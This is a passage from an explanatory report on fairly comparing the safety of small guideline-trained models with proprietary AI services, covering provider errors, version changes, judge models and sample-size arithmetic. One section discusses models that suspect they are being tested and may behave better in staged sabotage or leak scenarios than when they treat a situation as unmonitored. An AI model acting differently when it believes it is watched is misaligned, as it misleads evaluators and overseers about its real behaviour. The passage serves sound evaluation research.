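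This problem arose in Eslamimehr's experiment, where 46 of 840 calls ended in a provider error, including 17 of the 84 calls to Claude Opus 4.7. Such errors could be safety blocks, rate limits or technical faults. The experiment did not count them as refusals. That is reasonable when the cause is unclear, but it means a provider that blocks many harmful requests gets no credit for doing so.

Comparing a proprietary service with a small model's weights is valid when the question is what an ordinary user would encounter. A firm choosing between a paid service and a downloaded model needs this comparison, with the downloaded model tested behind any filters the firm plans to add. A claim about training, such as that guideline-conditioned data made a small model as safe as GPT-5, requires comparing the models themselves, without added filters. If the provider's filters are unknown, researchers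 can only report how the small model compares with the service.

Model settings can also complicate comparisons. Nakao and Takemoto turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, but could not for the Gemini Pro models. This made conditions more uniform for most models, but also meant testing some proprietary models in a weaker form than their users might choose.

### Old rivals and models that suspect a test

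The outcome of a comparison can depend on which proprietary model is chosen. Jia and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash behaved unsafely much less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a small model might outperform the older version but not the newer one. Providers also replace models quickly. If a paper takes a year to appear, the proprietary model it describes may no longer be in use, as happened with Labrador and GPT-4. The result can remain true of the named version, but it gradually becomes less useful as evidence about proprietary models in general.

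Newer models are also harder to evaluate, because some generate comments that they may be in a test. If a model behaves better when it treats a prompt as a test, its score will overstate its safety in ordinary use, though such a comment alone doesn't prove that its behaviour changed. This matters more in staged scenarios about sabotage or leaks, which are meant to show how the model behaves when it treats the situation as unmonitored, than for a plain request for a bomb recipe, which the model should refuse either way.

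Test scenarios that look artificial could bias the comparison in favour of either model. A highly capable proprietary model may detect that a scenario is artificial and behave more carefully, while a small model responds as if it were real. But a small model trained on thousands of synthetic requests may respond cautiously to anything written in that style. Evaluators can check for this bias by writing each test case in two versions, one typical of benchmarks and one modelled on real conversations, and testing whether either model behaves worse on the realistic version.

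### A design for a fair comparison

Suppose a developer has trained an 8-billion-parameter model under a privacy guideline that includes the tracking rule, and wants to compare it with a current proprietary model. The claim might read: "In English conversations of up to five turns, with unaltered weights, the small model breaks the guideline on harmful requests at most two percentage points more often than the proprietary model, and refuses harmless requests at most two percentage points more often." The developer should set these limits, the exact model versions and the scoring rules before seeing any results.

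The comparison needs more than two versions, because each answers a different question.

| Version | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Trained small model, weights only | How safe did the training make the model? |
| Original small model with the guideline in its prompt | Was training better than a prompt? |
| Trained small model with the filters its users would run | How safe is the downloaded system in practice? |
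| Proprietary service with the guideline in its prompt | Can the small model match a stronger one that knows the same rules? |
| Proprietary service with its normal settings | What would an ordinary user get instead? |

It is easy to forget to test the proprietary model with the guideline in its prompt. Without this test, the small model could win merely because nobody told the proprietary model that, for example, every refusal must suggest an alternative. Labrador's lead over GPT-4 disappeared when GPT-4 was given the guideline in its prompt.

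The test requests should come from people and models that had no part in making the training data. Every harmful request needs a harmless counterpart of similar length and style. A request to hide a tracker, for example, could be paired with a request to find a hidden one. For a larger follow-up study with 600 harmful and 600 harmless requests, Eslamimehr proposes using 40% of the requests to choose which models to compare and keeping the other 60% locked until the researchers have decided how to analyze the results. A developer could do the same and also use the open 40% to check the prompts and the judges.

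All versions should get the same number of attempts and an output limit high enough to finish their answers. Ten answers per request would show both the average rate of violations and the share of requests that produce at least one violation. The developer should compare each measure only with the same measure for the other model. Both models can be tested with attacks that work through text alone, but attacks that need access to the weights can't be run on the proprietary service, so their results belong in a separate report on the small model. The developer should record blocked requests as blocked, and report the proprietary service's violation rate with and without them.

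Two judge models from families unrelated to either model being compared can label the answers with the guideline in their context. People can then blindly label a random sample of answers from every version, so that the developer can correct each rate for the judges' errors. Training the small model at least three times with different random seeds would show how much the result depends on the seed.

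The acceptable difference determines how many requests the test needs. Suppose both models really break the guideline on 5% of harmful requests. With 1,000 requests and one answer to each, the 95% margin on the difference is 1.9 points, so the test would confirm that the difference is under the two-point limit only about half the time. With 2,000 requests, the margin falls to about 1.4 points and the test would succeed more than four times in five. Errors in the judges' labels would increase the number of requests needed, while giving both models the same requests would usually reduce it.

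Suppose the developer runs the test with 2,000 harmful requests, and the small model breaks the guideline on 6.1% of them and the proprietary model on 5.0%. The difference is 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 2.5. The difference is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero, but this does not show that the small model is as safe as the proprietary one. The interval also includes differences above two points, so the developer has not established the claim and needs either more requests or a safer model.
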